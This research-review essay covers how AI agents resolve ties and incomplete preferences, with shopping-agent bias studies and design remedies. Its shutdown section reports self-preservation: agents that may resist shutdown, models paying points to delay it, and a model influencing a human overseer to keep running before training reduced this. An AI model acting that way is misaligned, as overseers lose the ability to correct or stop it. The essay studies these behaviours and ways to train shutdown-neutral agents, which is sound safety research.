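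But inertia can make an agent miss a gain. Suppose the agent starts with A, and the shop offers B now and will later swap B for A+. An agent that judges each offer alone refuses B and never reaches A+. To avoid this, it has to compare A with the final outcome of each plan.

### The argument against incomplete preferences

Some philosophers conclude from the losing swaps that the gap itself is irrational. Chang suggested a money pump of this form in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson develops the case for completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). The argument needs five premises:

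1. The agent prefers A+ to A, and finds B incomparable with both.
2. When it prefers neither of two options, it may choose either.
3. What it may choose at any point depends only on the options it can still reach.
4. It knows in advance which offers are coming.
5. If an informed agent's preferences allow it to pay for something it could have kept for free, those preferences are irrational.

The second premise allows the agent to swap A+ for B. Once it has B, it can no longer get A+, so the second and third premises together allow it to swap B for A. The fourth premise rules out ignorance as an excuse for ending up with A instead of A+, and under the fifth, the gap is to blame.

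The argument against gaps is weaker than the one against circular preferences. In Gustafsson's opening example, a professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant one at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. A dean charges $20 for each of three exchanges, all of which the professor prefers to make, and the professor ends up with the original contract and $60 less. The agent with the staplers never prefers a losing swap and could refuse either swap without going against any preference. Someone can still accept the fifth premise and hold that merely permitting the loss is a defect.

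### Refusing anything worse than what one gave up

The usual reply rejects the third premise, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that gave up A+ for B may not then trade B for A. A coin or a default can still decide the first choice, between A+ and B.

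This rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which offers are coming and predicts its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A+ and now faces two options, and the rule forbids the better one because it is worse than A+. Because the agent's preferences are transitive, the other option is also worse than A+. But an agent that looked ahead would have seen that everything on this path was worse than A+, and would not have turned A+ down.

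Gustafsson holds that it is irrational for a preference to depend on what has already happened. Thornley answers that this matters little to an engineer, who needs to know only whether an agent can make a plan and keep to it. That answer leaves open whether the agent is reasonable. A better answer is that if an agent may reasonably let position on a page decide between two incomparable options, it may presumably let its own history decide too. The history serves only as a tie-breaker here, and unlike page order, it protects the agent from a loss.

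Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) states the reply formally. Petersen's agent compares whole plans and rules out any that is worse than another available plan. It may then choose any remaining plan, unless that plan is worse than an alternative that was available earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects what happens, as long as it knows the structure of the decisions ahead.

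### What the rule demands of an agent

An agent has to remember the options it turned down as well as what it now has. It needs to record only the best option it turned down, because anything worse than the steel stapler at $12 is also worse than the same stapler at $11. But an agent that begins each session with no record can give up A+ on Monday and accept A on Tuesday, however well it reasons within a session. Two copies of an agent that serve the same user without sharing records can do the same.

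The agent must also recognise that A is worse than A+, which the older shopping models that overlooked 1% discounts would often have failed to do. And it needs some foresight, because when new options appear unexpectedly, it can already have given up something better. This can also happen to an agent with complete preferences.

Another worry, which Petersen calls the trammelling concern, is that memory turns arbitrary choices into fixed ones. Once the agent has swapped A+ for B, it will refuse A every time, and an observer who sees only the later choices will record a preference for B over A. Petersen answers that the agent could have chosen either plan at the start, so following one through doesn't show a preference for it. Unforeseen options do close some gaps in the agent's preferences, but Petersen proves that this has a limit. If the options are sorted into groups so that the agent can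 compare any two within a group and none across groups, at least one option from each group will always remain open to arbitrary choice.

A critic replying to the essay objected that this moves the problem to the beginning, because the agent picks a plan arbitrarily and then acts as though its preferences were complete. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue similarly in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments or modify themselves in ways that fill the gaps. This hardly matters for two staplers, since keeping the light one is as good an outcome as any. It would matter a great deal if the gap were there for safety, because an agent that had picked a plan in which it keeps running might defend that plan against its operators.

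### Training an agent to have no preference about shutdown

Thornley's proposal for shutdown uses a gap in this way. An agent with complete preferences will rarely be neutral about when its operators switch it off, since any small advantage of running longer breaks an exact tie, so it may resist. Thornley therefore proposes a gap between any two courses of events of different length. This gap is supposed to remain however much either option changes, whereas ordinary gaps close if one option changes enough. For example, someone who dislikes raisins may stay torn between pistachio and mint ice cream if the mint has chocolate chips, but not if it has raisins.

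In practice an agent can usually affect only the chance of an early shutdown. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent with these preferences won't pay to change that chance. Take an agent whose task scores 10 points if shutdown comes early and 30 if it comes late:

| The agent's choice | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early / late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the shutdown alone | 50% | 10 / 30 | 20 |
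| Spends 2 points to delay it | 10% | 8 / 28 | 26 |

An agent that maximises its expected score gives up the 2 points. Thornley's agent ignores the probabilities in the second column and compares the scores for each length separately. Giving up the points lowers its score at both lengths, so it keeps them.

Because Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, an agent has this gap if it varies its choice of length at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward that trains this behaviour. The agent collects coins on a small grid, and pressing a button gives it more time. It repeats the same grid many times without any memory of earlier attempts, and on attempt i its reward is

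λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coins the agent collected, m is the most it could have collected in the length of time it chose, k is the number of available lengths, a is how often it has already chosen this length, and λ is a number below 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in its first three attempts. On the fourth, collecting every available coin earns a reward of 0.85 if it chooses the long one again and 1.17 if it chooses the short one. An agent that can't remember its choices, and so can't alternate, does best by choosing each length half the time and collecting as much as possible in either.

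The simple agents of Thornley, Roman and colleagues learned to do this. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained neural networks and tested them on 200 unfamiliar grids. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it splits evenly between two. Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0, and those with the new reward scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training algorithm. The new agents also collected a larger share of the coins available in the time they chose (74%, against 67% and 64%), perhaps because choosing at random kept them from memorising the training grids.

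### Tests on language models

Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on written descriptions of such grids. In 1,000 new descriptions, it took the best long option 436 times and the best short one 564 times. The same model trained on an ordinary reward took the long one every time. In another test, a model could score higher by influencing a human overseer so that it ran longer. Training with the new reward reduced how often it did this from 91% to 47%.

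A June 2026 write-up of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports tests on two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, with new kinds of task. Before training, Qwen gave the longer option a probability of 99.5% on average, and Llama gave it 79%. Afterwards both were within two points of 50%. The researchers then gave them choices like the one in the table above, which the training had not included:

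| | Qwen3-8B, before / after | Llama 3.1 8B, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62% / 30% | 42% / 23% |
| Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59% / 0.6% | 53% / 0% |

This is evidence that the training carries over, because added randomness would have moved both models towards 50%, not well below it. But the theory requires an agent that never accepts a lower score to delay shutdown, and 30% is well above zero. Control questions also cast some doubt on Llama's result. When delaying shutdown improved the score for each length, Qwen tended to choose the delay, as it should, while Llama still tended not to. Llama may have learned partly to avoid anything that affects shutdown.

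The researchers read these probabilities directly from the models, so the results don't include the step that turns probabilities into actions, which could undo the training. Under greedy decoding, a model with a 49–51 split between long and short will choose the short option every time, and by Thornley's definition it will have a preference. Greedy decoding would also make Qwen refuse to pay on nearly every prompt, so it would help with one half of the intended behaviour and eliminate the other.

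### The cost of being neutral

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutral agents do worse work. On one grid, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the normal time, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4. A neutral agent presses the button half the time and averages 3. It still gets a perfect score on the researchers' measure of usefulness, which compares each attempt only with the best result for the length chosen. The loss grows without limit as the later coins become more valuable.

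Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected value of the coins is closer to what people mean by usefulness. Thornley argues that neutral agents could still be useful in that sense, since they would act much like a person who is certain they cannot influence when they die. Nobody has yet tested this on realistic work.

Thorstad also doubts that agents need this kind of neutrality. A dog may prefer to eat what it finds on the ground and still drop it when its owner says so. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once someone asks. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown similarly. Its robot aims only to satisfy a human's preferences, and it receives the human's wish to switch it off along with those preferences. Thornley accepts that it would be better to train an agent that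 reliably does what people want, and offers neutrality as protection in case training fails to produce one. How much performance is worth giving up for that protection depends on how likely such a failure is, which these experiments don't measure.

### When each rule is defensible

Tossing a coin is defensible whenever the options are equally good, however often the choice comes up. Between incomparable options, it is defensible for a single choice, or for a series if the agent remembers what it gave up. With that memory, the agent in the stapler example ends with A+ or B, never A. The agent also needs an outside source of chance, because Gu and colleagues found that a model may correctly identify that it should choose at random and still fail to do so. A coin is a poor way to choose between options that the user would rank, which is Thorstad's complaint about the grid.

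Inertia needs no coin and no record of past offers, so it suits an agent with little memory. But it needs a status quo, and it is safe only if nobody has set that status quo to exploit the agent. In the earlier example, a shop that puts the steel stapler in the basket can make the offer worse by up to 1.6, perhaps by raising the price, before the agent switches to the light one. A shop can't influence the result of a fair coin toss this way.

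Choosing whichever option the page favors each time is the hardest rule to defend. It does no more harm than a coin flip in a single choice between equally good staplers. But over a series of choices between incomparable staplers, it has the weaknesses of both other rules, because the agent can lose money through its own swaps and the shop controls which swaps it makes.

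## When does an arbitrary choice have serious consequences?

If two staplers are equally good for the user, an agent that picks one arbitrarily does the user no harm. This is the best reply to worries about how agents break ties, and it applies to many of the small choices they make. *Decision and Support Mechanisms under Platform Information Overload* (2026), a study of simulated college applicants, offers some support for this reply. Each agent listed eight degree programmes and later made the list again. The second time, 52% of the programmes were different, but on average the new lists matched the applicants' preferences just as well and led to admission just as often.

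The reply also applies to near ties, because an agent that picks the slightly worse of two staplers loses only the difference between them. In one test by Allouah and colleagues, GPT-4.1 overlooked a 1% discount in about 9% of trials. On a $12 stapler, that would cost a user an average of about one cent per purchase.

An arbitrary choice can have serious consequences when the options only seem equally good, the action cannot be undone, other people gain or lose from it, many copies of an agent break ties the same way, or someone else controls how the options are presented.

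### Ties that are only apparent

An agent may treat options as equal because it has missed a difference. Allouah and colleagues showed models eight listings that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to buy the higher-rated listing in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 15.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never failed. In some failures of this kind, the model's explanation treated all the listings as identical. In others, the model mentioned the better offer but mistakenly dismissed it, for example as a display error, so it was not breaking a tie.

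These mistakes are cheap because the differences are small. An apparent tie is more dangerous when the options look alike to the agent but differ a lot for the user, as with the stapler for the travel bag. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which this can easily happen. In this Microsoft project, some agents shop for customers and others represent restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. The benefit to the customer is

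U = V × F − P

where P is the price and V is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. F is 1 if the purchase meets all the customer's requirements and 0 if anything is missing.

Suppose a customer wants outdoor seating and a taco plate, which costs $12 on average. A restaurant that charges $12 and has outdoor seating gives the customer a benefit of $24 − $12 = $12. One that charges the same price but has no outdoor seating gives $0 − $12 = −$12. The search results contain only names and descriptions, so the two restaurants may look equally good until the agent asks about seating.

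The agents often accepted an offer after little comparison. All the models tested accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, since it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

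Accepting the first offer is different from favouring the top of a list. In a separate test with three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position in the search results about equally often. An agent that pays for the first acceptable offer stops looking, which saves time if the offers are equally good but costs the customer money if a better one would have arrived later.

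Customers also did worse when their agents had more businesses to consider. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (at minimal reasoning effort) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues hypothesize that agents with more results talked to more unsuitable businesses and then accepted a poor early offer. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, so some of the loss may come from contacting the wrong ones.

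### Actions that cannot be undone

Whether a choice can be reversed matters when the agent could be wrong that the options are equally good, because a reversible choice gives the user a chance to correct the mistake. If the outcomes really are equally good, being stuck with one is no worse than being stuck with the other.

Suppose an agent has to free up disk space and finds two folders that look identical. There is a 10% chance that they aren't, in which case each holds work that would cost the user $500 to redo. Deleting either folder therefore costs the user $50 on average. Moving one to cheap storage, where the user can recover it, frees the same space for $1. The agent has no reason to prefer one folder to the other and may pick either. But it has a reason to store the folder instead of deleting it, and it would overlook this if it treated the whole decision as arbitrary.

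Similarly, a stapler the user can return is better than an identical one sold as final, unless the agent is certain of what the user wants. The college lists are a harder case. They were equally good by the study's measures, but those measures are averages, and a student who enrols in one programme can't easily find out whether another would have suited her better.

### Sellers and job applicants

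A shopper may not care which of two identical staplers arrives, but only one seller gets the money. Allouah and colleagues used a mock shop, ACES, to show how much a seller's place on the page can matter. For each of eight kinds of product, they generated 500 pages with the same eight listings in random positions. They also randomly varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added badges such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". They then used each model's purchases to fit a formula that gives every row, column and other feature a score.

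For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row scores 1.224 more than the bottom row. Compared with the fourth column, the second scores 0.557 more, the third 0.416 more and the first 0.297 less. If all eight products were identical, the formula would give each slot a probability of

p = exp(row + column) / Σ exp(row + column)

where the sum runs over the eight slots. For the second column of the top row, the numerator is exp(1.224 + 0.557) ≈ 5.94 and the sum is about 22.02, which gives 27%. The same calculation for every slot gives:

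| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Bottom row | 3.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |

If position had no effect, each slot would get 12.5% of sales. A seller in the best slot would make eight times as many sales as one with the same product in the worst slot. For GPT-4.1, the calculated share is 37% in the top left corner and about 4% in the worst slot. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it ranges from 20% to 6%.

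Allouah and colleagues also converted the scores into money. With Claude Sonnet 4, a seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could charge 113% more without losing sales. The figure was 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the headphone experiments of Buecheler and colleagues, a premium of only about 3% was enough to cancel the advantage of first place for the price-sensitive models. Much of the difference is probably due to the products. The headphones differed only in price and a sales message, whereas the ACES listings also differed in brand, rating and reviews, so price had less influence on the choice. The 113% is also partly an extrapolation, because few of the random price changes in ACES doubled the price.

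Position still affected the models' choices when Allouah and colleagues replaced the picture of the page with a plain text list of the same data, so the effect doesn't depend on the models misreading the picture. By the formula, Claude Sonnet 4 would buy the first of eight identical products in the list 30% of the time and the last 4% of the time. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first product, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third.

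In hiring, an arbitrary choice between equally suitable candidates may deny one of them a job. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two suitable CVs, one with a male first name and one with a female first name, and asked which candidate was more suitable. Each model was given every pair twice, with the names swapped the second time, to separate the effect of the name from that of the CV. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), the study covered 70 professions, and nearly all the models favoured candidates with female names.

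In a later report for the Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2026) also found that most models tended to choose the first candidate in the prompt when being selected was good for the candidate.

An employer with two equally good applicants loses nothing by taking the first one listed. But the other is then rejected because of the list's order, which may depend only on the alphabet or on who applied earlier. A coin toss would also disappoint one of them, but would give both the same chance.

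### Many copies with one tie-breaker

Suppose 1,000 agents each buy one of two identical staplers offered by different sellers. If every agent picks fairly and independently, each seller will make about 500 sales, with a standard deviation of about 16 (√(1,000 × ½ × ½) ≈ 15.8). If the agents all see the same page and take the first listing, one seller will make all 1,000 sales, although the users are equally well served in both cases.

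Agents don't have to behave identically for this to matter. If the picks of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always match, the standard deviation for n agents is

√( n/4 × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

If 1,000 agents each have a 50% chance of choosing a seller, the standard deviation of its sales is about 16 when their choices are independent. It rises to 52 when the correlation between any two agents' choices (ρ) is 0.01, 159 when ρ is 0.1 and 500 when ρ is 1. A correlation of 0.01, too weak to notice between two agents, can therefore more than triple the random swings in a seller's income.

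A shared rule has this effect only when the agents also see the same page. If the shop shuffled the listings separately for every visit, each seller would again get 500 sales, give or take 16, even if every agent always took the first listing.

An arbitrary choice can shut an applicant out of many jobs when employers all break ties the same way. Suppose an applicant ties with a rival for each of ten jobs. If every employer tosses a coin, the chance of losing all ten is about one in a thousand. If every employer uses a model that picks the first name on an alphabetical list, an applicant whose name comes second each time loses all ten.

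Copies of a model also change together. While Allouah and colleagues were writing up their study, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the official Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the preview version, the odds of buying a product were about 7% higher in the bottom row than in the top row. In the official version, they were 80% higher in the top row. The new version also favoured different products. The Fitbit Versa watch and the Kenmore washing machine each saw their share of purchases in their category fall by about 25 percentage points, with no change to their listings. The researchers shuffled the positions in these trials, so the losses reflect a change in which products the model favoured, not its new preference for the top row.

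Gemini 2.5 Flash's behavior changed again, though the model kept the same name. In early August 2025, being in the top row raised an option's odds of being chosen by about 41%. By late September, the increase was 93%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 barely changed over the same period.

Sometimes agents that break ties the same way harm their users as well. Suppose two roads each take 10 minutes, plus 1 minute for every 100 cars. If 1,000 navigation agents split evenly between them, every trip takes 15 minutes. If they all break the tie by choosing the same road, every trip takes 20 minutes. The roads are equally good for each agent only if the others don't all choose the same one. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports in its title that agents and people can react in opposite ways to the same traffic warning.

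### Agents that copy one another

Agents can also come to share a tie-breaker when they see one another's choices. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, from October 2026, tested this with the titles and lyrics of 48 newly generated songs. Each agent chose exactly four titles, read those lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran 17 separate "worlds". In one, 1,440 agents chose without information about the others. In eight more, 720 agents took turns and saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. In the other eight, they also saw the list sorted by that number.

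They compared the results with Music Lab, a study from 2006 in which people had downloaded unfamiliar songs under similar conditions. To measure how far the counts pulled choices away from independent judgement, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(i) × log( p(i) / q(i) )

Here q(i) is song i's share of recommendations when agents choose alone, and p(i) is its share when they see the counts. If two songs split the recommendations 50–50 without counts, a 60–40 split with counts gives D = 0.02 and a 90–10 split gives D = 0.37, using natural logarithms. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human figure when agents saw only the counts, and about four times when the list was also sorted. GPT-5's divergence was close to the human figure when the list was sorted.

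How popular each song became depended a lot on who chose first. The table shows two correlations for the worlds with sorted lists. The first is between the songs' shares among the first 30 choosers and their shares among everyone who came later. The second is between their shares in these worlds and their shares when nobody saw any counts.

| Population | First 30 choosers and later ones | With counts and without counts |
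|---|---|---|
| People | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | 0.12 |

With the two weakest models in the table, later agents almost perfectly copied the ranking that the first 30 agents happened to produce. That ranking had little to do with what the same model recommended on its own. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also followed the early choosers but stayed much closer to what they recommended on their own.

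People recovered from bad starts more reliably than the models did. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with counts, the second half of the choices matched the independent ranking better than the first half. For the models, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change was close to zero when the list was sorted. The researchers point out that the models might still have recovered in longer runs.

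Position bias can't explain most of this herding, because most of the models showed little of it when the list was randomly ordered and had no counts. Only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly favoured items near the top. People favoured early places much more, so some of their herding with sorted lists may come from looking at the top of the list. People and models may therefore differ more in their response to popularity than it appears. An agent can also pass a test for position bias and still break ties the same way as thousands of others, by choosing the more popular option.

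Following popularity is sensible when it reflects many separate judgements. Here it reflected the judgements of copies of one model, which differed only through chance and a short description of each agent's age, country and musical taste. Copies like these add much less evidence than the same number of people would. The comparison with people is rough, however, because the people in Music Lab listened to real recordings, chose how many to try and downloaded songs instead of recommending them.

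### When someone else controls the frame

A harmless position bias can cost users money once somebody arranges the page to exploit it. Suppose two sellers offer the same stapler, one for $12 and the other for $12.30, and an agent will pay up to 3% more for whichever offer is listed first. A shop that earns more from the more expensive offer can list it first, and the agent will buy it. Each user loses 30 cents, so 1,000 users lose $300. A shop that can make a series of offers can take more, as in the swaps between steel and light staplers.

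Shops can also influence an agent's choice more strongly with badges than with product order. In the formula Allouah and colleagues fitted, an "Overall Pick" badge raises a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the text-only lists, the badge raises it from 10% to 58%, 56% and 73% respectively. The researchers assigned the badges at random, so the badges carried no information in the experiment. In a real shop, an agent can reasonably give a badge some weight, but it usually can't tell whether the shop chose the product for its quality or its profit margin.

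The market simulation in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* takes most of its position bonus (0.90 of 1.30) from ACES. Its results therefore show what could happen if real agents behaved like those in ACES, but aren't separate evidence that they behave that way.

Sellers can change how a product appears without changing the product. Allouah and colleagues chose one product at random in each category and gave GPT-4.1 the product's features, a screenshot of the page and the sales figures for all eight products. They asked it to write a title that would appeal more to the shopping agent, without inventing features. For a mouse pad, the new title added "Large" and put "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" nearer the front. The mouse pad's share of purchases by GPT-4.1 rose by 21.8 percentage points. The same title raised its share by 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 2.0 points with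 Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the Gemini increase could be due to chance.

The experiment covered 24 combinations of product and shopping model. In 18 of them, the new title made no detectable difference, and in the other six it raised the product's share by 9.0 to 23.6 points. The average gain was 2.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 for GPT-4.1 and 4.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Some of these gains may have come from clearer information, which helps the user. Only one seller rewrote its title in each test, so the gains might shrink if all eight sellers did. Sellers who tried many titles instead of one might gain more.

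In *Magentic Marketplace*, a business could gain an advantage just by replying faster. If agents nearly always accept the first offer, a restaurant may earn more by replying a second sooner than by improving its food or cutting its prices. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses could start competing on response time. They didn't observe this because their market was static, and businesses couldn't learn from earlier sales.

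### Do the tasks force a decision?

Many of these experiments required the agent to choose. The standard ACES prompt included the instruction to "select one product to purchase". Agents in the hiring study had to pick the more suitable of two candidates, and those in the herding study had to pick exactly four songs. In ABxLab and BiasBusters, agents had to choose one product or one tool.

Forcing a model to choose one option can exaggerate the problem, depending on the task. The forced choice in ACES is fairly realistic because someone who needs a stapler eventually has to buy one, although a real agent could first ask what the stapler is for. But a recruiter with two equally good CVs can interview both applicants, so asking a model to pick one forces a rejection that might not be necessary, at least at the screening stage.

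To test the effect of their limit on reading, the herding researchers let agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four. With sorted lists, the average divergence from independent judgement fell from 1.19 to 0.75, and all 13 models showed a decrease. The four-song limit therefore made the herding worse but didn't create it.

*Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) removed the limit and let agents select as many of 114 scientific papers as they would actually read. Agents that chose alone took between 10 and 29 papers, and those that saw information about other agents' choices took between 8 and 22. The agents were selective even without a limit, but this doesn't show how they would handle a tie, because an agent that likes two papers equally can take both.

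Of the shopping studies, *Magentic Marketplace* gave agents the most freedom, since they decided which businesses to contact and when to pay. Yet it found one of the strongest biases, a tendency to accept the first offer even when agents were free to wait for a second.

### Harm in simulations and harm in deployment

None of these experiments involved a real purchase, a real job or a real college place. They are good evidence that the tested models had these biases, because the researchers controlled the order of the options and much else. They are weaker evidence of harm. In ACES, the clearest losses to users were the missed discounts and ratings, while the position effects mainly moved sales between sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* measured losses to customers directly, but its customers, menus and prices were artificial.

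Outside the laboratory, the harm could be smaller or larger. A user may check the basket before paying, and a shop that sorts by quality makes the first listing a good choice more often than random shuffling does. ACES also left out the product pages, where an agent might have found a reason to prefer one product over another. But real sellers can keep adjusting their listings to suit whichever model buys the most.

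The models also change quickly. A later poster by Allouah and colleagues, which includes GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3.0 Pro, again reports that position effects differ between models. Newer models have since replaced these too.

Even the field data that Wadi and Ma used came from human shoppers, not agents. A shop could measure harm in deployment by randomising the order of its listings for visiting agents, recording what they bought and checking how many users returned the product or paid more than they needed to. California's shuffled ballots provided this kind of evidence about voters.

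## What should designers do about it?

Allouah and colleagues told the models in their mock shop to ignore position, which would be the simplest remedy, but the instruction made no significant difference. They also told the models that the shopper was sensitive to price. The models then responded more strongly to price, as intended, but position still had a significant effect.

The same models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, made almost no mistakes when the prompt set a budget or named a colour or a brand. They probably do worse with "ignore position" because, unlike "buy a blue one", it gives them no reason to prefer any of the products.

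Changing the model's settings doesn't help much either. When Blankenstein and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's temperature from 0 to 2, the average of its tool and position bias fell only from 0.350 to 0.285. Rewording the model's standing instructions changed which tools it favoured but didn't make it choose evenly among them. The more promising remedies give the agent better information or move part of the choice into ordinary software.

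### Stating preferences in advance

If a user states a preference, the agent may not need a tie-breaker. In ABxLab, one sentence about the user influenced agents' choices more than any nudge did.

Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*, reports on Tool-Lab, a simulated shop in which Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University had eight models choose between coffees. The models had to request each piece of information, such as a product's price or weight, separately. Some prompts clearly asked for the lowest price per unit of weight, and others were vaguer. In some sessions, each request had a simulated $10 charge. The table shows how often the models bought the coffee with the lowest unit price.

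| Goal | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 94% | 83% |
| Vague | 89% | 29% |

The vague goal therefore lowered performance by 5 percentage points when information was free and by 54 points when there was a charge. With a vague goal and a charge, the models often skipped the weight of the package, which is needed to work out a unit price. Skipping it would usually be sensible if a user really had to pay $10 to learn how much a bag of coffee weighs. But the result suggests that a vague goal lets an agent skip the facts it needs to tell the options apart.

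Small differences in how users state a budget also affect what agents spend. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), which tests agents on filling a basket within a budget, compared several wordings across 22 combinations of models and settings. Agents spent an acceptable amount 87% of the time when the user gave an explicit range and 85% when the user gave a maximum, but only 49% when the user wrote "around" a figure. They often spent too little, apparently because they read "around $50" as "at most $50". A form that asks for a lower and an upper limit would avoid this.

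Asking for preferences in advance takes the user's time, and a saved profile can go out of date or be applied to the wrong purchase. Models may also follow a profile too rigidly, as they did in ABxLab. People often construct their preferences while answering, so the questions can create the preferences they record. "How many sheets do you staple at once?" is a safer question than "Would you pay $20 for a good stapler?", because the second suggests a price.

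### Letting the agent answer "either", ask or decline

No profile covers every purchase, so an agent also needs a way to report that its instructions don't settle the choice. The surrounding program can accept four kinds of reply:

- *One option*, with the reason for preferring it.
- *Either*, with a list of the options the agent finds equally acceptable.
- *A question*, naming the missing fact and how the answer would affect the choice.
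- *None*, if no option meets the request.

The program must handle each kind of reply differently. It can draw from the list when the agent answers "either", and pause the purchase when the agent asks a question. If it treats every reply except a product number as an error and tries again, the agent is still forced to choose.

An agent that is unsure what the user wants should ask explicitly, because the user can't answer a question that stays in the agent's reasoning. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on incomplete instructions, applies the right standard. It counts a run as asking for clarification only if the agent explicitly asks the user or the controlling program for something the task needs. Uncertainty in the agent's reasoning doesn't count, nor does stopping without a result.

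The extra replies can also make an agent worse. When Hosseini and colleagues added "not enough information" as an option, Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to choose it even when the correct answer followed from the facts. Some models in the study by Mahajan and colleagues gave neutral answers almost every time. Designers therefore need to test the extra replies on complete requests as well as incomplete ones.

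### When is a question worth asking?

A simple rule compares the likely benefit of the answer with the cost of getting it. The agent should ask if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer would change its choice, L is what the user would lose by getting the wrong option, and c is the cost of the interruption and the delay. Between two identical staplers, L is zero, so no question is worth asking however uncertain the agent is. If there is a 20% chance that a $12 stapler is the wrong kind and the user can't return it, a question is worth up to $2.40 of the user's time.

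The hard part is estimating p. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to ask when an answer would be valuable. In one test, its agents asked questions on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and complete. The second measure is more informative, because an agent that always asked would score 100% on the first. Some other methods led agents to ask at similar rates but differed substantially in how well the agents judged when to ask.

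Several recent tests count needless questions. *LHAW* (2026) removes details from long tasks and flags agents that repeat a question, ask for something the task already states, or ask three or more questions for little improvement in the result. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites another benchmark that penalises both asking too much and failing to ask for help when the task requires it. According to its review of earlier work, agents perform worse when details are missing, and letting them ask questions recovers only part of the loss.

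One reason for the partial recovery may be that users can't always answer an agent's questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 700 incomplete software tasks, estimating how much each kind of missing information contributed to success and which questions a simulated user could answer. Designers need both estimates, because even an important question is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. When an agent asks a question during a run, *AM-Bench* estimates what the question would have achieved by giving that run the average result of three runs with complete instructions. This in effect assumes a perfect reply, so the estimates are better read as an upper limit on the benefit of asking.

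### Looking for the answer before asking

An agent can sometimes find the missing fact without asking anyone, for example in records of previous orders. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that rely on the same busy person for answers. In each period, an agent can search the records or do work that doesn't depend on the missing fact. It can also submit a question, and withdraw it if a search succeeds first.

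Let p now be the chance that the records contain the answer at all, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

Suppose the probability that the answer is there is p = 0.6, and a search finds it with probability α = 0.5 if it is. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. The chance for the next search falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three. Each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

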